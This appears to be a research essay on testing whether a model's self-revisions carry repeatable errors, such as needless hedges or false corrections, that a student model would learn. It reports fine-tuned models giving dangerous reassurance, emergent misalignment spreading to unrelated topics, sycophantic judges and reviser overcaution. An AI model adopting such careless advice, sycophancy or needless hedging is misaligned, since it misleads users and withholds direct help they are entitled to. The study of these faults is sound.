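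| Wrong answers in training | Finance, obvious errors | Health, obvious errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 | 71 | 87 | 76 |
| 75% | 51 | 51 | 37 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts include almost no dangerous answers when 10% to 25% of the data was wrong, although the paper's abstract warns that those levels dramatically degrade performance. In programming, 3% of answers were poor or dangerous after training with 10% wrong data, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o. The share rose to 10% with 50% wrong data and to 49% with 90% wrong data.

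In each case, the share of dangerous answers was below the share of wrong answers in the training data, so the students did not amplify this fault. The researchers tested at temperature 0, which suppresses behavior that the model would show only some of the time. GPT-4o could already answer nearly all the test questions correctly before fine-tuning. When the training errors were subtle, the model that rated the students' answers may have missed similar errors.

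A different measure, the share of answers rated "excellent", does support a warning. In finance, it fell from 89% for the original model to 16% after training on data that was 90% correct, and in law it fell from 78% to 9%. But the experiment had no model trained only on correct answers. The correct training answers may have been shorter or plainer than those GPT-4o normally writes, in which case the incorrect answers would have had little to do with the drop.

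Most of the wrong answers the paper quotes from the trained models reassure the user and dismiss precautions, though their topics vary widely. One tells a retiree that there is no need to keep detailed records of business expenses. Another blames cramps in the gums on a lack of vitamin C and says a dentist visit is unnecessary. A third suggests investing everything in high-risk stocks and relying on credit cards in an emergency.

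This behavior spread beyond the subject of the training data. A model trained on mostly wrong financial advice recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil and told another user that scuba diving requires no training. When 90% of the financial answers in the training data were wrong, the researchers rated 22.5% of the model's answers to unrelated questions as harmful if the errors were obvious and 38.9% if they were subtle. With 75% wrong, the shares were 9.5% and 5.0%, respectively, and with half or less wrong, they were zero. Models trained on faulty programs gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions at any level. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on insecure code did have such effects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

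The errors spread from finance to burning oil, which suggests that the student had learned something more general than false statements about finance. The financial data gave it no reason to learn any fact about cooking fires, but could have taught it to give careless reassurance. This result is only an analogy for false corrections, because the wrong answers in the training data were harmful as well as confident, and they made up most of that data wherever the effect appeared. A self-revision pipeline usually has a smaller share of wrong answers, and many of them, such as a wrong date, are harmless in tone.

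Training a model on confident answers can do harm even when the answers are true. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on questions and answers, some about facts it did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it began to give more wrong answers about facts it had known before. One explanation is that such examples teach a model to make claims it has no basis for.

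False corrections probably have the same property. If the student shares the reviser's base model and the draft was right, the replacement contradicts the answer the student would have produced. A student that can't recognize "Sydney" as false may still learn that its own knowledge is a poor guide to the expected answer. The comparison isn't exact, because Gekhman and colleagues used facts that were new to the model, whereas a false correction conflicts with a fact the model already has.

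The closest evidence on supervised fine-tuning with real self-revisions is still the arithmetic puzzle experiment by He and colleagues. Unfiltered revisions improved the student model, but correct revisions improved it more. The scores count only right answers, so they don't distinguish a student that failed to learn a rule from one that learned to be confidently wrong.

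## Revising the same draft many times

Before training a student, a developer can check whether the reviser repeats its errors by having it revise the same drafts several times. A single pass shows only how often it errs. The test needs a few hundred drafts, written for a random sample of the pipeline's own prompts, and about five revisions of each. Apart from the drafts, anything that varies in the real pipeline, such as the random choice of a principle, should vary in the test too. A careful reader then scores every revision against a reference, such as the number of hedges that the answer warrants.

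### Estimating the three parts

Suppose there are *n* drafts with *K* revisions each. Let *e*ᵢₖ be the error of the *k*-th revision of draft *i*, and *ē*ᵢ the average error on that draft. The estimates of the shared shift, the variance of the sampling error and the variance of the prompt-specific error are

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bar e_i, \qquad \hat\sigma_s^2 = \frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(e_{ik}-\bar e_i)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}(\bar e_i-\hat b)^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_s^2}{K}$$

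The sampling variance measures how much revisions of the same draft vary around their average. The prompt-specific variance measures how much these averages vary between drafts, after subtracting the variation expected by chance. This correction is needed because an average of *K* revisions still contains some sampling error, so the averages would differ even if the reviser treated every prompt alike.

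The *intraclass correlation*, long used in psychology and medicine to assess measurements, combines the two variances:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

It is 0 if errors vary only between revisions of the same draft, and 1 if every revision of a draft has the same error. The invented data below give the errors, measured in hedges, for four revisions of each of six drafts.

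| Draft | Errors in four revisions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| B | 1, 3, −1, 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 2, −1, −1 | 0 |
| D | 3, 0, 2, 3 | 2 |
| E | 2, −1, −1, 0 | 0 |
| F | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 |

The shared shift is one extra hedge. The squared deviations from each draft's average add up to 36, and dividing by 6 × 3 gives a sampling variance of 2. The six averages have a variance of 0.8, but chance would contribute 2/4, or 0.5, which leaves 0.3 for the prompt-specific error. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.3/2.3, or 0.13. Without subtracting the 0.5, it would have been 0.29. The reviser seems to add more hedges to drafts A and D, but much of that difference could be chance.

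Six drafts are too few for a real test. The standard error of the shared shift, the typical error in its estimate, is 0.37 hedges. With 300 drafts and the same variances, it would be 0.05.

The intraclass correlation does not measure the shared shift. If every error in the table were two hedges larger, the correlation would still be 0.13, but the student would learn to add three needless hedges per answer instead of one. A developer should therefore check the shared shift first.

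The formulas also work for faults that are either present or absent, if a present fault counts as an error of 1 and an absent one as 0. Suppose a reviser spoils 20% of the correct drafts. It might spoil the same fifth of them every time, or it might spoil each of them one time in five. A single round of revision looks the same in both cases, but the intraclass correlation is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

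A wrong reference for one prompt shifts all the errors on that prompt equally, which usually inflates the prompt-specific variance. If the reader who sets the reference tolerates too many hedges on every prompt, this hides part of the shared shift. Neither mistake changes the sampling variance, which depends only on differences between revisions of the same draft.

### How many drafts and how many revisions

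The variance of the estimated shared shift is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{nK}$$

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for repeated tests of AI agents. If the total number of revisions, *nK*, is fixed, the first term shrinks as the number of drafts, *n*, grows, and the second stays the same, so it is better to revise more drafts fewer times each. In the paper's example, 400 runs on 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on 10 tasks.

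However, one revision per draft can't separate prompt-specific error from sampling error. For the intraclass correlation, written ρ, a standard approximation for roughly bell-shaped errors is

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)^2\,[1+(K-1)\rho]^2}{K(K-1)(n-1)}}$$

If ρ is 0.5 and the developer can produce 1,500 revisions, the standard error is about 0.03 with 500 drafts revised three times each, or with 300 drafts revised five times each. It is 0.05 with 50 drafts revised 30 times each. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03.

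Omitting the subtraction makes a small number of revisions look worse than it is. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tools such as web search. Their formula for the variance between questions omits the subtraction. On the easiest questions, their estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.648 with two runs per question to 0.561 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but the missing subtraction alone would produce a fall from about 0.64 to 0.56. Their advice to use 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones may therefore be more cautious than a corrected estimate requires.

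More drafts don't solve this problem, because the same bias affects every draft. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, showed this with the difference between two models' scores on mathematics questions. With five answers per question and no correction, the estimated variance between questions had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

The intraclass correlation can also mislead because it is a ratio. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, it was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as an improvement in consistency. But their figures imply that the variance between runs on the same question rose from about 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o failed almost every time, so its results could hardly vary. GPT-5's correlation was higher because its success rate differed much more from question to question. A developer comparing two revisers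 should therefore report the variance between questions and the variance between runs, as well as the ratio.

Temperature also affects the ratio. On a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the variance at temperature 0.8 was between repeated answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most of it was between questions. The total variance was similar at both temperatures. Errors will therefore look more repeatable in revisions sampled at a low temperature than they are in a pipeline that samples at temperature 1.

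### Measuring how much of the error varies

A related measure includes the shared shift. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving unpredictably. For each question, they split a model's error into the squared bias, which is the error of its average answer, and the variance around that average. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the variance's share of the total error over a set of questions:

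$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)}$$

A value of 0 means that the model repeats its errors exactly, and a value of 1 means that its average answer is right and all its error is scatter. For errors measured by amount, such as surplus hedges, the measure becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{b^2+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

In the invented example this is 2/3.3, or 0.61. The bias term combines the shared shift with all the prompt-specific error, so the measure doesn't show whether a repeated error is common to all prompts.

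Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question. Their estimates for a whole set of questions settled at around 30 samples, but those for individual questions had not necessarily settled by then. For multiple-choice questions, they sampled three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes the effect of the examples. In a self-revision pipeline, the effect of a randomly chosen principle would likewise count as sampling error.

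Across science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split each question's samples at the median length. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. The results for model size were mixed. In one family of models, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but similar or higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones.

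Hägele and colleagues also averaged several answers to each question from the model o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias didn't change. The same averaging should remove sampling error in training. If revisers behave like these models, long critiques might add more of the kind of error that averages out, but their experiments did not include revision.

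*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. The increase in variance would then come from the questions, not the models. The experiment can't rule this out, but the cause matters less than the measurement to someone who only wants to know how much a reviser's errors vary.

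### When the most common answer is right

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem in the measure. In the multiple-choice experiments on model size, each sample is a single letter. The main version of the measure averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and it replaces each zero with a tiny number to make that possible. Let *p*ᵣ be the share of samples with the right answer and *p*ₘ the share with the most common answer. Graham and colleagues show that

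$$\text{error} \approx (1-p_r)L, \qquad \text{bias}^2 \approx (p_m-p_r)L, \qquad \text{variance} \approx (1-p_m)L$$

where *L* is a constant of about 27.6 that cancels out of the ratio. When the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the bias is zero, so all the error counts as variance, however rare it is. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers, with these results.

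| Right answers | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Eight | One | 1.000 |
| One | Eight, all the same | 0.125 |
| Four | Three of one kind, two of another | 0.997 |
| Three | Three of one kind, three of another | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score for incoherence, above one that answers at random.

Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong, so it can rise as a model improves. Suppose a weak model always gives the same wrong answer to each of 50 questions out of 100 and is right 80% of the time on the rest. With one sample per question, about 10 answers would differ from its usual ones and 60 would be wrong, a ratio of 0.17. Suppose a stronger model has only 10 questions that it always gets wrong in the same way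 and is right 90% of the time on the rest. About 9 of its answers would differ from its usual ones and 19 would be wrong, a ratio of 0.47. The stronger model changes its answers slightly less often, but its error-incoherence is nearly three times as high.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test for three families of open models. Error-incoherence, which is a ratio, was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of the families. Four other measures, including how often two samples of the same question disagree, were lower for the largest model in all three. The apparent rise with model size therefore seems to come largely from the use of a ratio. The finding about reasoning length is harder to explain this way, because the ratio tends to rise with accuracy, and accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning.

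The original researchers have also accepted that the name caused confusion. In the discussion of a critical post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. Another stressed that the measure describes the make-up of the errors, not their number, and agreed that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent.

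A version of the problem remains with ordinary squared errors. Suppose every prompt has a 30% chance of getting a revision with a needless disclaimer. For a fault with rate *q*, the squared bias is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so variance makes up 1 − *q* of the mean squared error, or 70% here. The intraclass correlation is 0, because no prompt is worse than another. The student will learn the shared shift of 0.3 disclaimers per answer, even though both figures make the fault look random.

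Graham and colleagues also object to treating all variation as a fault. A question may have several reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference between the options. For example, one revision of a café's business plan might contain two hedges and another three, and a careful reader might accept both. If the reference allowed only two, this harmless variation would be counted as sampling error. Letting the reader set a range of acceptable values, and counting only values outside it as errors, avoids this problem.

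In their own test, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions meant to leave little room for ambiguity or indifference. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Answers from widely used OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, with each position weighted by how often it appeared. Graham and colleagues concede that they have no independent check that their questions are unambiguous, and that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent.

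They also separated the effect of a prompt's wording from the remaining variation. They asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. Where answers varied appreciably, the variation within one wording was several times the extra variation from changing the wording. A developer could likewise group revisions by principle to see how much of the apparent sampling error comes from the instruction.

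### Wrong answers that recur in every sample

The test by Graham and colleagues doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a model that takes the same false position 20 times gets a perfect score. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error *self-consistent* if a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They call all other errors inconsistent.

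In tests of nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that variance made up a smaller share of larger models' errors on easy questions. A stronger reviser may therefore make fewer errors on simple factual prompts but repeat a larger share of those errors.

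Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. The chance that all 15 samples are wrong is then less than 4%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples are wrong rises to about 40%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would therefore vary from sample to sample in a pipeline that uses temperature 1.

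They also tested four error detectors. The first uses the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the second uses the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. The fourth is a probe trained on the model's internal activations. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

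| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because these errors don't vary in meaning. The drop in the other rows is more informative. Even the probe, which was trained on labelled right and wrong answers, was worse at detecting self-consistent errors. Of the four methods, the model's own judgement is most like a critique in self-revision, and it was only modestly better than guessing. A reviser is therefore likely to leave many of these errors in place.

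Tan and colleagues improved detection of self-consistent errors by adding a probe on a second model, which often doesn't share the first model's errors. They did not establish what causes these errors, but suggested that they may come from widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

### Repeatable errors without a pattern

Revising a draft many times takes little work when nobody has to score the results, so a developer may choose to do without a reference answer. The developer can then estimate only the sampling variance, because the other two estimates require knowing the right answer. If a reviser names Sydney as Australia's capital in all 20 revisions, the sampling variance is zero, just as it would be if every revision named Canberra. A developer who took agreement as a sign of confidence and kept only the prompts on which the revisions agreed would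 keep both sets.

A reference solves that problem, but it doesn't show whether a repeatable error will carry over to new prompts. Suppose one reviser always adds two hedges to medical answers and removes two from business answers, in a dataset with equal numbers of each. Another always adds or removes two hedges depending on a checksum that the student can't compute. In both cases the shared shift is zero and the intraclass correlation is 1, but only the first reviser's errors follow a pattern the student can learn. More revisions of the same drafts wouldn't distinguish the revisers, because they differ in how their errors relate to the content of the prompts.

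## Testing for a common direction and for predictable errors

Five tests can show whether a reviser's errors share a direction or follow from the prompt, and none of them requires training a student.

### Counting increases and decreases

The simplest test starts with one feature, such as the number of hedges, that the developer chooses in advance. The developer counts it in each draft and in its revision, and sets aside the pairs in which the number stayed the same. If *n*₊ revisions contain more hedges than their drafts and *n*₋ contain fewer, the statistic is

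$$z = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{n_+ + n_-}}$$

If increases and decreases were equally likely, *z* would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty. Suppose 300 drafts yield 90 revisions with more hedges, 40 with fewer and 170 with the same number. Then *z* is 50/√130, or about 4.4, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

This *sign test* ignores the size of the changes. If the 90 increases added one hedge each and the 40 decreases removed three each, the revisions would contain 30 fewer hedges in total, so the developer needs the average change as well. Each draft should count only once, because several revisions of one draft aren't independent. A developer who tests twenty features should expect about one to pass by chance. The developer can avoid these false positives by choosing the features on half of the drafts and testing them on the other half.

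A change is not necessarily an error, since a perfect reviser would add hedges to drafts that had too few. With a reference, the developer can check whether the average error of the revisions differs from zero. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) ran this version of the test on forecasts. Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimated the chance of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the estimate minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average errors were +0.118, +0.071 and +0.140, so all three models overestimated the chance of a yes on average.

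Opposite errors on different kinds of prompt can average out to near zero. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that can't be looked up. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at around two million, so a model's average error depends on the mix of questions. But they sorted the questions by their true answers, which a student doesn't have. Even an ideal guesser who is unsure of a quantity will usually guess too high when it turns out to be unusually small. To find errors that a student could learn, a developer has to sort the prompts by something visible in them, such as their topic.

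### Drafts with a known fault

In the second test, the developer plants drafts already known to be right or wrong. For each prompt, the reviser receives a right answer in one run and a wrong answer of similar length and tone in another. The developer then measures the repair rate *R* and the spoiling rate *S*. With natural drafts, these rates are difficult to compare because the wrong answers come mostly from harder questions. Planted drafts remove this difference in difficulty because every prompt has both a right and a wrong draft.

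Planted drafts can also have errors in either direction, such as too few or too many hedges. In this invented example, the reviser halves the draft's error and then adds one hedge.

| Error in the planted draft | Average error after revision |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 |
| +2 | +2 |
| +4 | +3 |

The reviser adds hedges to good drafts, removes them from very cautious ones, and leaves drafts with two hedges too many unchanged. If the natural drafts already had a surplus of about two, increases and decreases would balance and the sign test would show no common direction. Repeated revision moves every draft towards a surplus of two. A draft that started with the right number of hedges would have an average surplus of 1 after one round and about 1.9 after four, the number of rounds in *Constitutional AI*.

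Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how to build such material in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, which presents a benchmark for models that judge answers. They assembled answers from a bank of true and false statements, so they knew each answer's quality. They wrote some answers tersely and gave others authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated one every time, although it marked answers down for obvious padding. This preference would be hidden in ordinary answers, because a longer answer may also contain more content.

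This test can detect only the kinds of fault the developer thought to plant. The reviser may also treat drafts with planted faults differently from its own drafts, as Tsui's experiments on models' blind spots suggest. A developer can reduce this difference by sampling the reviser's own answers to questions with known solutions and using a right and a wrong answer to each question as the test drafts.

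### Reversing the opinion or the instruction

A third test keeps the draft fixed and reverses a cue in the prompt. For example, the user says in one version that Australia's capital is Canberra and in the other that it is Sydney. The statistic is the share of revisions that name Canberra in the first version minus the share that do so in the second. If the shares are 96% and 71%, the user's opinion shifts the share by 25 percentage points. The user should give no evidence for the opinion, because a reviser should respond to a good argument.

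A developer who counts how many answers change at all will also count changes caused by sampling. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of models as judges, therefore reports both how often a verdict stays the same after the researchers add a biasing cue and how often it stays the same when they run the judge again without changes. If 20% of revisions differ between the reversed prompts and 12% differ between identical runs, only about 8 percentage points are due to the reversal.

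Susceptibility to such cues varies widely between models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve biases and found sycophancy scores ranging from 8.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39.7 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that scores low as a judge may still be swayed as a reviser, since it then has to write a new answer instead of choosing between existing ones.

The developer can reverse the instruction in the same way. Suppose that revisions have an average error of +1.2 hedges after a request for more caution and −0.4 after a request for more directness. Half the difference, 0.8 hedges, is the effect of the wording. The midpoint, +0.4, would remain in a dataset that mixed the two requests equally. It may come from the reviser's tendency to hedge, or the request for caution may be the stronger of the two. GPT-6-astra's hedging varied so much across nine requests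 that a developer should try several pairs of opposing requests.

Reversal can't reveal an effect that both versions share. If the reviser becomes more confident whenever a user states any opinion, the two versions will show the same increase. A third version of the prompt, without an opinion, would expose it.

### Predicting errors from the prompt

The fourth test can distinguish a reviser that over-hedges on medicine from one whose errors follow a checksum. The developer scores the revisions for a large set of prompts, trains a simple model to predict the signed error from the prompt alone, and tests it on held-out prompts. Near-duplicate prompts must stay on the same side of the split, or the model can succeed by remembering them.

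The statistic is *R*², the share of the variance in the new errors that the predictions explain. Predicting each prompt's average error perfectly would still leave the sampling error in single revisions unexplained, so *R*² can't exceed the intraclass correlation except by chance. If the intraclass correlation is 0.4 and *R*² is 0.1, then at least a quarter of the prompt-specific variance follows a pattern that the student could learn. A model that only counts words would come close to the limit for the medical reviser but would explain none of the variance for the checksum.

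Prompt length and word counts make good first predictors. A linear probe on the student's hidden state, the numbers it has computed by the time it finishes reading the prompt, is a stronger one. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), such a probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. It scored 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also compares probes with simple predictors based on words and length. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions. These probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, in models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

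A model's hidden state therefore contains a good deal of information about which of its answers will be wrong. But these studies predict whether a first answer will be right. A search found no study that predicts the direction of a reviser's errors. For false corrections, which need not have a direction, the developer could predict whether the reviser will replace a correct draft with a wrong one.

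A positive result is more informative than a negative one. If word counts predict the error, a language model can almost certainly learn to predict it too, but a probe may fail because it was trained on too few examples. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred prompts can also fit noise. Repeating the procedure with the errors shuffled between prompts gives the score expected by chance.

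Like the intraclass correlation, this test misses the shared shift, so the developer has to test the average separately.

### Searching for differences that nobody has named

All these tests require the developer to decide what to measure. Some tools instead compare two sets of texts and propose differences. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) introduced a system that searches for a plain statement, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of one set than the other. In *VibeCheck* (2024), a language model proposes ways in which two models' answers differ.

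A newer tool uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed each text through one model and recorded which features were active. They then ranked the features by how much their frequency differed between two sets of texts. This method cost between an eighth and half as much as asking a language model to find the differences, and on average it found larger differences.

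Jiang and colleagues also looked for features of prompts that tended to occur with particular features of answers. In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune an open model called Tulu 3, they found that mathematical prompts with lists and formulas tended to have answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the answers. Tulu 3 learned the phrase and used it most readily for problems with several parts and a named character, but also for some programming questions. A language model that searched the same data did not find the connection.

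In this real case, a student model learned a habit that it could predict from the prompt, from data that another model had written by following instructions. The phrase is harmless, but a search that finds it could also find a needless disclaimer that appears only on certain topics.

In self-revision, the natural comparison is between drafts and revisions. Many of the largest differences would be intended, such as the removal of shoplifting tips, so a person would still have to judge which are faults. The tool can find only differences that its features represent. Any candidate fault should then be checked with a sign test on new drafts, because a search over thousands of features will always find some differences by chance.

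*Persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, look for a trait instead of particular words. The developer does have to name the trait, such as sycophancy. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and take the difference between its internal activations as a direction, *v*. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for screening a training example with prompt *x* and answer *y*:

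$$\text{score}(x, y) = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

Here *a* stands for the model's activations, and *y*′ is the answer the model would give without further training. A high score means the example is likely to push the model towards the trait. If the student starts from the same model as the reviser, the draft can serve as *y*′, which avoids the slowest step. In *Constitutional AI*, the student started from an earlier version of the model. The same directions may still be useful there, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished model.

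Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which half of the examples were faulty, such as bad medical advice. They scored every example, removed those with the highest scores and trained again, which generally weakened the unwanted trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, an established method that estimates how each example changes the trained model.

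The scores were much less reliable for incorrect mathematical solutions, which have little obvious connection to a trait such as malice. A simpler variant that leaves out *y*′ sometimes failed completely on these solutions. False corrections in technical answers may be equally hard to find this way. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recommends first testing a model's traits by prompting, then using the vectors as confirmation.

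### A second model as the reference

Several of these tests need a reference, and careful readers are slow, so a developer may want a second model to judge the revisions. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

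Some of this agreement probably arises because one wrong option is more plausible than the others. The agreement is still a problem when the second model serves as a reference, because that model will approve a revision that makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If *n* opinions have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of *c*, their average is as precise as that of

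$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

independent opinions. The formula follows from the variance of an average of correlated errors, the same calculation as for revisions that come in batches. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*c*, so with a correlation of 0.5 no panel is ever worth more than two independent opinions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Three strong models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate than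 a panel of smaller open models, but their errors were more alike. The table applies the formula to these studies and to those on forecasting and estimation.

| Study and opinions | Number | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong judges | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, judges | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
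| Spiro, forecasters | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, answers from one model | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, answers from different models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

A high effective number doesn't make a panel accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five open ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than the majority vote of the three strong judges alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

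The formula also leaves out any error that the models share on average. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of a yes by 0.11 on average, and adding more models with the same tendency would not remove that error. However, the correlation of 0.77 overstates the models' bias. Two forecasters who gave a 50% chance to every toss of a fair coin would have perfectly correlated errors and no bias. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so unpredictable outcomes probably don't explain all of the correlation between the models.

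Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into a shared shift, a question-specific error and a sampling error. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions and measured errors in powers of ten. After they subtracted the average error for each question and run, the remaining errors in different samples from one model had correlations between −0.01 and +0.03, so the sampling errors were effectively independent. But the question-specific error made up about 91% of the variance for a typical model, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%.

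The question-specific errors were also similar across models. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 without the common tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Sampling a second model many times would remove its sampling error but leave most of the error it shares with the reviser. The models were fairly small and did not reason at length, and questions that call for a rough guess may produce unusually large shared errors. When the models revised their own estimates without seeing any others, the error fell by only about 1%.

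Xu and colleagues identified a further problem with judges that compare answers in pairs. Suppose a judge's preference for revision A over revision B depends on

$$(\theta_A - \theta_B) + \beta(x_A - x_B)$$

where θ is quality, *x* is 1 for a hedged revision and 0 otherwise, and β is the judge's bias towards hedging. Raising β by any amount and lowering the quality of every hedged revision by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore show whether the judge is biased or the hedged revisions are better. The researchers could separate the two by presenting the same content with and without the extra clauses, because they knew that those clauses added nothing. With hedges, someone has to decide first whether they are warranted.

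### What a human-checked sample adds

People can make that decision for a small random sample, and the sample can then correct the model's average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse a method called prediction-powered inference. It takes the rate *p* that the model judge reports on a large set, and subtracts the judge's average error on *m* examples that people have checked:

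$$\hat\theta = p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\text{judge}_j - \text{human}_j\big)$$

Each verdict is 1 if the revision contains a needless hedge and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model finds needless hedges in 30% of 10,000 revisions. Of another 300 revisions, the model finds them in 93 and people find them in 66. The model's rate on those 300 is 9 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 21%.

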